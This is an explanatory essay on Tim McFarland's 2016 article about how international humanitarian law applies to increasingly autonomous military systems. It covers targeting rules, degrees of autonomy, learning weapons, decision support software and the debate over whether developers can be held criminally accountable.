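# Tim McFarland's "Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems"

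## The article and the law it applies

*Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016) is a law journal article by the Australian engineer and lawyer Tim McFarland. It examines what changes under international humanitarian law (IHL) when military equipment takes over work that soldiers used to do, performing some or all of a task without waiting for a human command. Examples of such equipment include a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself and a cargo helicopter that flies without a pilot. IHL, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight.

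The *International Review of the Red Cross* published the article in issue 900, dated 2015, and Cambridge University Press put it online on 8 March 2016. McFarland checked its web references in May 2015, so the technology it describes is more than eleven years old. The treaty rules it applies date from 1977 and are still in force.

McFarland took a degree in mechanical engineering and worked in various information technology jobs before he studied law, according to the opening pages of his 2020 book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*. The University of Queensland's profile, *Dr Tim McFarland*, also lists a degree in economics and a period in the IHL department of the Australian Red Cross. The book grew out of his 2017 doctoral thesis at Melbourne Law School on the status of autonomous weapons under IHL. Much of its third chapter, which explains the technology, repeats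 the article.

The article is the technical groundwork for a longer project, whose main legal conclusion came later. In a review of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Westphal quotes the conclusion that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to states that want to continue developing and using autonomous weapons. The Australian Research Council and the US Air Force's research office helped fund the book. McFarland takes no position in it on whether states should build such weapons.

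### The rules that govern an attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. McFarland chose it as his legal frame partly because it bound 174 states when he wrote. The United States is not a party, but several of the Protocol's rules restate customary law, which binds every state because states generally follow it and accept it as law. Lawyers disagree about how much of the Protocol is customary law. On the rule about precautions, McFarland contrasts a judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose judges thought the rule had become custom, with the lawyer Christopher Greenwood's argument that parts of it go further than custom does.

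To see where each rule applies, suppose an officer plans to fire a guided missile at a warehouse on the edge of a town. Scouts report that the enemy stores ammunition there, and families live in the houses next door.

The first legal check, the weapons review, took place years earlier, when the officer's government was developing or buying the missile. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war. Some states outside the Protocol also carry out such reviews, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. A missile that nobody could direct at a specific military target would fail the review,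 because the Protocol treats any attack with such a weapon as indiscriminate.

The principle of distinction requires the officer to direct the attack only at combatants or military objectives. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An ammunition store in use by the enemy clearly meets this test, but a store of grain for the townspeople does not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the officer must presume that they are.

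Even if the warehouse is a lawful target, the officer must call off the plan if the expected harm to the families and their houses would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule of proportionality contains no formula or ratio. The officer has to weigh two quite different things against each other before the attack, on incomplete information. This is one reason many critics of autonomous weapons doubt that software could ever apply the rule.

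The duty to take precautions in attack gives the officer a list of things to do about both rules:

- do everything feasible to verify that the warehouse really is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- warn the residents, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

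The Protocol places the first two of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That phrase identifies people by the decisions they make, regardless of their rank or who fires the weapon. The Protocol assigns the duty to cancel to no one in particular and requires only that the cancellation happen. These details matter much more once software does part of the planning, watching and cancelling than when one officer does all of it.

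Suppose the warehouse turns out to have held grain, the strike kills several residents, and the officer had skipped a drone flight that would have revealed the mistake. Two kinds of responsibility can follow. The state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and under the Protocol it may have to pay compensation if the officer broke the rule on precautions, even if nobody meant any harm.

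Criminal liability is personal and much harder to establish. Under the Protocol, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker acts wilfully. A disproportionate attack is a war crime if the attacker also knows that the civilian harm will be excessive. Superiors can also be liable if they knew, or had the information to conclude, that a subordinate was about to commit a breach and did not take the feasible steps to prevent it. An officer who was merely careless may therefore have committed no war crime, even though the state has broken the law. This can happen with any weapon, but much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they would make it happen more often.

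### The debate McFarland joined

The public argument about these weapons grew rapidly from November 2012. According to *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the United States that month became the first country to publish a policy on them. The policy, a Department of Defense directive, defined an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Similar definitions are still widely used.

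Also in November, Human Rights Watch (2012) and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They argued on legal grounds that such weapons could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians or apply the human judgement that proportionality requires. They said the weapons would also create an accountability gap, in which a machine causes unlawful harm but the law cannot hold any person responsible, because cases against the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer would each run into serious difficulties. They had non-legal objections too, including that machines feel no compassion and that leaders might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

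Within months, Michael Schmitt, then head of the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied that the report conflated two questions, whether a weapon is unlawful in itself and whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, accepted that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but wrote that lawyers would have to judge the others, and each use of them, case by case. He added that if autonomous weapons could not meet the standards that Human Rights Watch cited, customary law would already prohibit them, even without a new treaty. He also thought a ban in 2013 would be premature because it might rule out systems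 that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman published another case against a ban in the same year, and Hollis (2017) treats it and *Losing Humanity* as the two poles of the debate.

Schmitt's distinction is legally correct, and the Protocol has separate rules for the two questions. But the distinction did not settle the dispute, because much of the disagreement was about technology. Human Rights Watch expected that machines would be unable to follow the rules, while Schmitt thought the report had not accounted for likely progress. Both agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so both views were forecasts.

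Diplomats took up the subject in 2013. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched publicly in April, and in May the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts. Governments chose the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as their forum. It is a 1980 treaty with five protocols that ban or restrict particular kinds of weapon, including a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. On 15 November 2013 the CCW's 117 members agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts the following May, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms*. Just Security, a law and policy site, listed the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom among the governments that agreed.

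The first meeting took place in May 2014 under a French chair. The second ran from 13 to 17 April 2015 under a German chair (United Nations press release, 2015), a few weeks before McFarland was checking his references. In 2016, after a third meeting, the CCW's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office (*Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*). The group was still meeting a decade later.

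### What the article sets out to do

McFarland's aim was more modest than that of either side. He wanted to give lawyers an accurate account of what autonomy in a machine is, so that they could work out what the law requires of it. The article does not test autonomous systems against each rule of IHL. On whether developers could be liable for war crimes, for example, McFarland refers readers to a 2014 article he wrote with Tim McCormack. He also leaves open what should count as a "decision" in legal terms, although much of his argument depends on the word.

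Many of McFarland's sources are ones few lawyers would have read, including textbooks on control theory and robotics and a NASA study of how much autonomy to design into a crewed spacecraft. They fit his approach, which starts with which people make which decisions and how that changes when a machine does more of the work, rather than with how well a machine can recognise a civilian. This approach had some precedent in a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which recommended thinking about autonomy as collaboration between people and systems rather than as a property of the vehicle alone. Schmitt had already quoted that recommendation, but McFarland, who cites the same report, gives the idea a much larger role.

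Two choices of vocabulary follow from this approach. First, McFarland writes about autonomous military *systems*, where most of the debate was about weapons. The term covers any military hardware or software that does its task with less operator input than a manual system would need, whether or not it can hurt anyone. His examples include a pilotless cargo helicopter and a long-range surveillance programme. He uses the broader term because some legally important decisions happen outside weapons. If software identifies the warehouse in the earlier example as an ammunition store, and an officer then fires an ordinary missile at it, the software has carried out part of the task of distinction, though it is not a weapon in the usual sense. Remotely piloted drones fall outside the article because a person controls their critical functions by hand.

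McFarland also declines to distinguish between "automated" and "autonomous" machines. Writers who do so usually call a machine automated if it reacts to set triggers in a predictable way, and autonomous if it can cope with situations its makers did not spell out. Human Rights Watch, for instance, put "automatic weapons defense systems" in a category of their own, and Schmitt gives the example of the Phalanx, a naval gun that can detect and engage incoming missiles without an order. McFarland observes that even engineers disagree considerably about the definitions. A Defense Science Board definition he quotes describes autonomy as what allows an action to be "automatic" or, within programmed limits, "self-governing", which covers both kinds of machine. The distinction also matters little for his purpose. When he writes that a computer "decides" something, he means only that it starts an action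 because of its programming and without a command from the operator, which is as true of the Phalanx as it would be of a far more sophisticated weapon.

The price of such broad terms is that they cover a great deal of equipment that worries nobody. Calling something an autonomous military system says almost nothing about whether it is a legal problem, so McFarland needs some other way to pick out the difficult cases. (In the 2020 book he returned to the narrower subject of weapons, and mainly to the functions of selecting and engaging targets.)

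McFarland contends that the systems that present legal challenges are those that people have programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates. In his view, programming a system this way moves control of those decisions, and responsibility for them, from the people who traditionally made them to the people who develop and deploy the system. He adds, more tentatively, that there may be limits to how well IHL can govern the changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons. He bases his argument on five factors concerning how these machines work and how people share tasks with them.

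## Autonomy as a relationship between machine and operator

### Autonomy is neither fixed nor uniform

McFarland's first factor is that autonomy varies by degree, function and circumstance, although people often speak of it as something a machine either has or lacks.

McFarland illustrates degrees of autonomy with a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 10 the computer does the whole job if its program determines that the job should be done, and tells the person only if the program determines that they should know. The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most in law. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action,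 informs the person in time to stop it, and otherwise carries it out, so an attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted.

A single number for a whole weapon would still be misleading, because an attack involves several different jobs. McFarland breaks it down with a six-step Australian targeting process, which he takes from a 2009 book by the military lawyer Ian Henderson:

1. find and observe the potential target and its surroundings;
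2. assess whether it is a lawful military objective;
3. take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm;
4. assess whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate;
5. fire the weapon;
6. keep watching, and cancel or suspend the attack if necessary.

In the warehouse example, a drone could do all the surveillance in steps 1 and 6 while the officer did steps 2 to 4 manually. The drone would be highly autonomous, but a person would still apply distinction and proportionality. A much simpler device that carried out step 4 on its own would raise far greater legal concerns.

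The level of autonomy can also change during a mission. A pilot may fly a drone by radio until the enemy jams the link, and the drone's software then either flies it home or carries on with the mission. Sometimes the crew changes the level on purpose. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, has a manual mode, in which a person gives the order to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target without that order, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Whether the Patriot is autonomous therefore depends on which mode it is in, and a weapons review has to cover both.

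### Autonomy describes a relationship with the operator

The second factor comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with making machines behave as intended. Control engineers call the thing under control the "plant" and whatever directs it the "controller". When a soldier fires a rifle, the rifle is the plant and the soldier is the controller. In an autonomous system, the soldier directs a computer that does part of the controller's work. The computer receives data from sensors and sends signals to actuators, such as a motor that turns a gun turret.

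McFarland treats autonomy as a way of dividing the controller's work between a person and a computer. He describes the division with the "OODA loop", a US Air Force model of how a pilot fights: observe, orient, decide, act. His example is the radar warning receiver, an instrument that detects enemy radar aimed at an aircraft. A pilot without one goes through all four stages unaided. The receiver takes over the observing and much of the orienting by picking up the signal and identifying the kind of radar that sent it. The pilot still decides whether to turn away or release chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. If engineers connect the receiver to the chaff dispenser, the equipment can go through all four stages by itself.

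Few people would say that such an aircraft had escaped its pilot's control. The pilot switched the equipment on, knows roughly what it will do and can switch it off. If engineers connected the same receiver to a missile that homes in on the radar, the engineering arrangement would be identical, but the legal position would be completely different because the missile could kill someone near the radar. The control diagram shows who does what but not which of those actions are legally significant, so McFarland also needs the idea of a decision that the law regulates.

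McFarland returned to the six steps in his 2020 book, which sets out what people and machines contribute at each one. He rejects the view that human involvement "would or could be entirely missing" from an operation with autonomous weapons. He is right in the sense that somebody always builds the weapon and sends it out, but this does not establish whether the law requires more human involvement in each attack.

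### Autonomous systems are still machines

McFarland bases most of his legal argument on the third factor. He imagines a drone with face recognition software and a rule to fire if a face matches one in its database with a probability of more than 95%. He argues that the people who set the rule and put it to use chose the victim, not the drone. They decided whose faces went into the database, set the threshold at 95% rather than 99%, and sent the drone to a particular place on a particular day.

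These decisions depend on each other more than the simple rule suggests. Suppose the software recognises everyone in the database but also mistakes one stranger in a thousand for someone in it. Over a remote camp with ten wanted fighters and a hundred other people, it would probably make no mistakes, and about 99% of its matches would be correct on average. Over a town with the same ten fighters and 10,000 other residents, the same software would also wrongly match about ten residents, so about half of its matches would be wrong. A developer who had tested it at the camp could truthfully say that it met the 95% standard, but it would not meet that standard if an officer used it over the town.

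Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, supports this view of the drone. He argues that target selection in military doctrine is a process of many stages that narrows a pool of candidates, rather than one act of choice. On that account, the people who compiled the database did much of the selecting before take-off. Ordinary language can easily hide their part. For example, the title of a recent news story by Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes what a Swedish drone did but omits that it relied on a map drawn by a person.

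McFarland's reasoning has four steps:

1. Computers only execute the programs stored in them.
2. This is also true of systems that learn from examples, because people write the learning program and the machine then executes the result.
3. The machine therefore makes no decision in the legal sense. IHL places duties on people and states, and McFarland thinks the possibility of machines becoming subjects of IHL is remote.
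4. The decision therefore belongs to people, namely those who developed and deployed the system.

McFarland put the conclusion more boldly in a 2018 post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, under the heading "Autonomous control is human control". He wrote that with an ordinary weapon a person decides during the attack, while an autonomous weapon executes a decision process that people specified earlier, so the choice between them is not a choice between a person's decision and a machine's. He accepted that the character of the human decision may change. An operator might still pick out each target, or might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave individual targets to the software.

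Two years later, in *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?* (2020), McFarland blamed much of the deadlock in the UN talks on disagreement about this point. On what he calls the mechanistic view, an autonomous weapon is a weapon with a very capable control system, and the legal question is whether a state and its soldiers can meet their obligations while using it. On the anthropomorphic view, the machine takes the soldier's place, and people ask whether the machine itself can obey the rules of distinction and proportionality. McFarland's arguments firmly support the mechanistic view.

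The first two steps correctly describe computers, and the third correctly describes the law today. But the fourth step concludes that because the machine did not decide to attack something, a person did. That follows only if somebody must have decided, and sometimes nobody did.

Suppose a company trains a drone to recognise enemy missile launchers, and most of its photographs of launchers show them under camouflage netting. The trained software may respond mainly to the netting. The drone later destroys a market stall with a net over it. Nothing malfunctioned, but no developer wrote, intended or knew of a rule about nets, and the officer who launched the drone did not know the stall existed. The machine made no decision in law, and it is hard to name a person who decided to attack the stall.

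In footnotes to *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, McFarland calls training "error-prone", because real situations will always differ in some ways from the examples, and quotes two engineers, Anthony Finn and Steve Scheding, who wrote that a system's overall state becomes harder to predict as its autonomy increases. Backstrom and Henderson (2013), in *New capabilities in warfare*, cited a 2008 US defence report on software that recognises targets automatically. The software had worked in the laboratory on unrealistically tidy data, but had not proved reliable in the field. At a symposium in May 2025, many of the scientists and technology experts present acknowledged that they still did not fully understand how future lethal autonomous weapons would reach lethal decisions, according to *The Law and LAWS*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre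 for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point.

A weaker version of the fourth step is still correct. People decided to build the drone, to stop testing it when they did, and to launch it near a market although they could not fully predict what it would do. The rules on weapons reviews and precautions apply to those decisions. But deciding to risk hitting civilians is different from deciding to hit these civilians, and that difference matters a great deal for criminal intent.

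The 2018 post addresses the problem only briefly. It states that human-written software determines every aspect of the weapon's behaviour "barring malfunctions". If the strike on the stall counts as a malfunction, the exception covers the cases that worry people. If it does not, human control includes behaviour that no human intended or foresaw, which is a strange use of the word "control".

### Weapons that learn

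A reader raised a version of this objection in the comments under the post. The reader could accept that the programmers were in control until the machine learned something, but could not see how anyone would anticipate what it might learn after that. McFarland replied on the ICRC page that developers would have to set limits in advance on what behaviour a weapon could learn, and verify the learning software like any other program, so that whatever it learned was guaranteed to be lawful.

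"Guaranteed" is a very high standard, and McFarland did not say that anyone could meet it. He also listed questions he thought nobody had fully answered. Must developers anticipate every change in the machine's behaviour, or only keep it within acceptable limits? Does a weapon need a new legal review each time it learns something significant, or should lawyers review the learning process itself? He conceded that the answers could change the debate.

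The reply sensibly advises an army not to use a weapon unless its developers can show that it will stay within its limits. But it is a weaker defence of the claim that autonomous control is human control, because it makes the claim depend on good engineering. A weapon whose developers failed to limit its learning would still be a machine running human-written software, but people would have much less control over it. Another reader asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture corresponds to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective. That question applies equally to a weapon that stopped learning at the factory, like the drone that attacked the market stall.

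Five years later, McFarland tried to answer some of his own questions in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (McFarland and Assaad, 2023), which deals with weapons that keep learning after deployment. McFarland and Assaad thought that a single review before deployment might be technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained of these weapons, since reviewers would have to foresee everything the weapon might encounter and everything it might learn as a result. Many other writers had proposed repeated reviews in the field, but Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield, and a review conducted after the weapon has learned may come too late.

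Their solution is for each review to cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything the weapon could reasonably learn before the next review. Developers would have to restrict the learning enough to make such a forecast possible. Not every change would require a new review. A gun that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle is getting better at a job that lawyers have already examined. If it learned to fire at targets closer to civilians than the lawyers had assumed in the original review, they would have to review it again, even if the change made the gun more effective.

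This position is much more careful than the one in the 2018 post, but it would be hard to put into practice. Each weapon in a large force might learn something different, and reviewers would need access to all of them during a war. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, also from the Lieber Institute, describes a related conflict that participants discussed at the 2025 symposium. Armies need to quickly modify autonomous weapons that an enemy has found ways to deceive, but they also have a duty to review the modifications.

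### Autonomy extends to systems that are not weapons

McFarland uses broad terms in his article because of his fourth factor. Software can shape a regulated decision without being a weapon, as did the software that identified the warehouse as an ammunition store.

This has held up well. Such software is now called an AI-enabled decision support system, and its use in targeting has become a policy subject of its own. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases, which are setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision support can contribute to all four, although its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. Armies reportedly already use it to generate lists of targets, for instance by finding people whose daily habits resemble those of existing suspects. An Israeli system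 called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerts operators when a target's phone shows that he is at a particular location. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of such software in the US-Israeli war against Iran, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

Decision support systems partly fit McFarland's argument that some decisions move to developers. As Blanchard and Bruun point out, both autonomous weapons and decision support can require people to make some targeting decisions during design, such as which general types of target the software should look for. But with decision support, a person still makes the decision to carry out a particular attack, so formally that decision has not moved to the developers.

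In practice, the software may reduce the officer's control. It determines which potential targets the officer sees and in what order, and people tend to trust a computer's output over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. An officer with two minutes to review forty names has the formal authority to reject any of them, but may be unable to check any. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the officer can end up passively approving whatever the system recommends. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) extends this concern to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which could displace human judgement from earlier work such as combining data from many sources.

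### Autonomous systems will work together

The last factor is that these machines will increasingly operate in groups. The projects McFarland cites include research on very small robots and a plan for an unmanned submarine that would release other drones. He also discusses "self-synchronisation", a military term for units that coordinate directly with each other instead of waiting for orders from above. In a footnote, he includes a forecast that the US military might have ten robots for every soldier by 2023, which did not come true.

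When machines work in groups, it is harder to say where a decision came from. For example, one aircraft's software might classify a truck as a missile launcher, a second program might assign the nearest drone to it, and the drone might fire. Each of the three programs could come from a different company and meet its specification. A weapons review of the drone alone would reveal very little about the risk to the truck's driver. McFarland's advice to look at the people behind the machine still makes sense, but there are many more of them, and perhaps none understands how the programs work together.

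Armies have not got as far with swarming as the projects of 2015 suggested. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes it as not yet fully mature but raising distinct legal and technical concerns, and recommends that definitions single it out. By the summer of 2026, one company had demonstrated swarming in Maryland, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which retold Katrina Manson's account for Bloomberg. An operator looked at a Cold War tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five spots on the image and pressed one button. Five small drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another. They would have followed the tank if it had moved.

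The operator chose the target and the points of impact, so this is far from self-synchronisation. A person could have done all of the six steps up to the firing. The sixth is less clear, because the account compares the drones in their final approach to unstoppable missiles. If a child had climbed out of the tank after the operator pressed the button, it is doubtful that anyone could have called the drones off. The same is true of many ordinary missiles, which armies have used for decades.

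## Who makes the decision and who answers for it

McFarland's central claim is that autonomy changes how people reach the decision to act, whereas other complex weapons take effect after that decision. On his account, a fire-and-forget missile raises few new legal questions, though it is technically complex, because it steers itself only after somebody has decided to hit the target. The Patriot raises more, even in manual mode, because its radar detects an object, its computer classifies the object and recommends it as a target, and the crew decide largely on the basis of that recommendation.

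### How a decision changes when it moves

McFarland describes three ways a decision changes when people build it into a machine. First, it becomes more general. An officer can decide whether to fire at a particular truck, while a developer can only decide what kinds of truck the machine should fire at. Second, the developer makes the decision earlier, often years before the battle. Third, the developer has to foresee the situations that the officer would have observed.

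All three changes played a part in an accident in March 2003, when an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. A British military inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because the people who wrote them had allowed for models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might use. The soldier who decided to fire relied on a judgement other people had made long before about what a missile looks like.

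Even before they had computers, armies made general decisions in advance. Rules of engagement are an example, although the soldier who applies them can notice something their author missed. A landmine is closer to the systems McFarland discusses. Whoever lays it decides in advance that it will explode under anything heavy enough, and nobody will be watching when it does. States eventually negotiated special treaties on mines, which suggests that the general rules of IHL can be inadequate for decisions made this far ahead.

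The drone that fires at any face matching its database with a probability above 95% shows the three changes in numbers. (This illustrative calculation is not McFarland's.) If the match scores are accurate, 96% of the faces with a score of 96% belong to the wanted person. On average, then, fewer than 5 of every 100 matches the drone fires on will be the wrong person. If the scores average 98%, the figure is 2.

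Somebody chose to accept that risk before the battle. A threshold of 99% would cut the maximum risk to 1 in 100, but the drone would ignore more of the fighters it was looking for. An officer who is unsure about a face can wait for the man to turn round, but the person who sets the threshold has to decide all such cases together, without seeing any of them.

The figure of 5 in 100 also doesn't hold if conditions differ from the tests, as with the drone tested at a remote camp and then used over a town. If dusk and dust meant that only 80% of its matches above the threshold were correct, 20 in 100 would be the wrong person. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may be a poor guide to new circumstances. There is also no agreement on how much error is tolerable. Bo asks, without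 answering, whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50% or only at 70%.

### Whether a developer could be guilty

McFarland says that responsibility moves, along with these decisions, to the people who develop and deploy the system. He argues that they are responsible in the sense that they had control over what happened, but leaves open whether a court could convict them.

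McFarland had already considered who answers for the decision in *Mind the Gap*, a 2014 article he wrote with Tim McCormack. They argued that as a weapon becomes more autonomous, the operator in the field has less control over it and its software developers have more. But when they examined how a court might hold a developer criminally responsible, they found serious obstacles in existing statutes and case law.

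One obstacle is that a war crime has to take place in connection with an armed conflict. Peretko, in *The Act of Killing*, cites McFarland and McCormack for the point that weapons development in peacetime, or in the lead-up to a war, happens too early to meet this requirement. This could exclude most developers, since armies usually try to buy weapons before they need them. It could also mean, oddly, that a programmer who updated the drone's software during the war might be open to prosecution, while the colleague who wrote nearly all of it two years earlier was not.

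A prosecutor might try to get round this by charging the developer with aiding a crime that someone else committed during the war. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers people who aid or abet a crime, including by providing the means. According to Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, McFarland and McCormack assumed that liability for aiding would apply to developers much as it had to the businessmen who supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to the Nazis. Winter objects that an aider must direct their help at a specific crime, which developers very rarely do.

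Winter takes the requirement of specific direction from a 1999 judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal, but the tribunal's appeals judges decided in 2014 that the law does not require it. The conclusion is probably still right for the ICC, because the Rome Statute requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The comparison with Zyklon B is also less helpful to a prosecutor than it seems. A British court convicted two of the gas's suppliers in 1946 because they knew that the SS was using it to kill people, whereas the developer of the drone that attacked the market stall had no comparable knowledge.

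The Rome Statute also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. A developer who programmed a drone to attack civilians and let an unsuspecting soldier launch it would fit this description well. Winter thinks such cases will be rare, since developers have little to gain from sabotage and their teammates would probably notice it.

In the more likely cases, where nobody wanted civilians to die, the main obstacle is proving intent. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that the ICC has read this strictly, so foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk is not enough. Other courts have been less strict. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) points out that "wilfully" in the law of war crimes usually covers recklessness as well as intention.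 If a developer saw in testing that the drone sometimes mistook a netted stall for a missile launcher, and released it anyway, a court that accepted recklessness might convict, but the ICC probably could not.

The 95% rule is a harder case. Article 30 treats people as intending a consequence if they know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An official who approves the rule for a campaign with thousands of expected matches can be almost certain that some of the dead will be the wrong people, without knowing which ones. A prosecutor could argue that this meets the knowledge requirement. The defence would reply that the crime of attacking civilians requires an attack aimed at civilians, and that everyone involved was trying to avoid them. I expect the defence would win, but no court has considered the question. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving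 an autonomous weapon.

Winter's own solution is joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal developed. In its extended form, people who share a criminal plan can be guilty of a further crime that one of them commits. The further crime must be a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan, and the accused must have known that it was possible and carried on regardless. For example, people who plan to drive civilians from their homes at gunpoint may all be guilty of murder if one of them shoots somebody dead. This standard is much easier to meet than intent. Winter would have courts presume that programmers in the armed forces could foresee violations and that ordinary commercial programmers could not. Courts would judge defence contractors case by case.

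But the shared plan must be criminal from the start, and Winter accepts that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. Winter also writes that the common purpose of military programmers would probably be to prepare to fight enemy forces, which is not a crime. The developer's guilt also depends on somebody else's, so if the officer who launched the drone at the market committed no crime, the developer cannot share in one. The ICC does not accept this form of the doctrine. The doctrine might work against programmers who knowingly helped a government with ethnic cleansing, but it would do little about accidents in an otherwise lawful war.

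Winter also argues that developers could not easily claim their weapon was unpredictable, because machine learning can produce quite stable behaviour. The evidence is that the program AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games of Go against rival programs. But Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so this is weak evidence about how a drone would behave in a war.

### The dispute over the accountability gap

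Human Rights Watch argues in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which shares its title with McFarland and McCormack's article, that these obstacles create an accountability gap. It accepts that an operator who uses an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians is guilty. Without that intention, it expects both the operator and the programmer to escape responsibility, because neither is likely to have foreseen the particular attack. If someone did intend a crime, the operator and the programmer could each blame the other, since both gave the machine something like an order.

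McFarland then considers command responsibility, which makes superiors guilty if they fail to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. A machine in the subordinate's place cannot have criminal intent, so it has committed no crime. The commander may also have had no warning. Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. The commander must also have had effective control, which could end if the radio link is lost.

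The first of these obstacles exists only if we think of the weapon as a soldier, the anthropomorphic view McFarland rejects. If the drone is a weapon, it is no more a subordinate than a rifle is. However, Human Rights Watch also considered the weapon analogy and thought it made no difference, because the operator would still not have foreseen the deaths. This seems right to me, so McFarland's view removes one step from the argument for a gap but leaves the problem of intent.

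The question of warning favours prosecutors more than the report suggests. The report asks whether a mistake by one robot would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same programming. If the software is identical, it seems that it would, whereas one soldier's crime is little evidence of what the next soldier will do. A commander who kept using the drones after the strike on the stall would be in a much worse legal position than the one who launched the first drone. The report itself says the gap is worst before commanders have such notice.

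McFarland (2020), in *Accountability*, a chapter of his book, denies that autonomy creates an accountability gap. Several writers accept his account of where control goes but still expect that in many cases nobody will be found guilty. Winter quotes that account with approval and finds that the usual forms of liability would rarely reach developers. Bo counts programmers among the many people who share control of these systems, but still sees a gap in current law. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, say that discretion moves "upstream" from the battlefield to designers and programmers, and that courts will have to adapt existing doctrines to reach them. Human Rights Watch and Crootof expect the same gap but start from the opposite premise, that the weapon itself determines whom to attack.

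The two positions are compatible because control can be divided among many people, while guilt requires one person with the necessary state of mind. Several people may have shaped the drone's behaviour by choosing its photographs, its threshold and where it flew. If each of them acted honestly, their combined contributions do not create an intention that none of them had.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, gave a different reply to the gap argument in 2023, pointing out that human warfare has such gaps too. A soldier who destroys a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime, even if it turns out to be full of civilians. Heller argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects the weapons to identify targets more accurately than soldiers do.

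Whether the gap is "larger" depends on how one measures it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers would wrongly attack 100 vehicles in a campaign and that courts could convict somebody for 5 of those attacks. Autonomous weapons would wrongly attack only 40, but courts could convict nobody. The number of unpunished attacks falls from 95 to 40, while the proportion that go unpunished rises from 95% to 100%. Someone who mainly cares about civilian deaths should prefer the weapons, though someone who thinks the threat of prosecution keeps armies careful may worry that wrongful attacks will increase over time without it.

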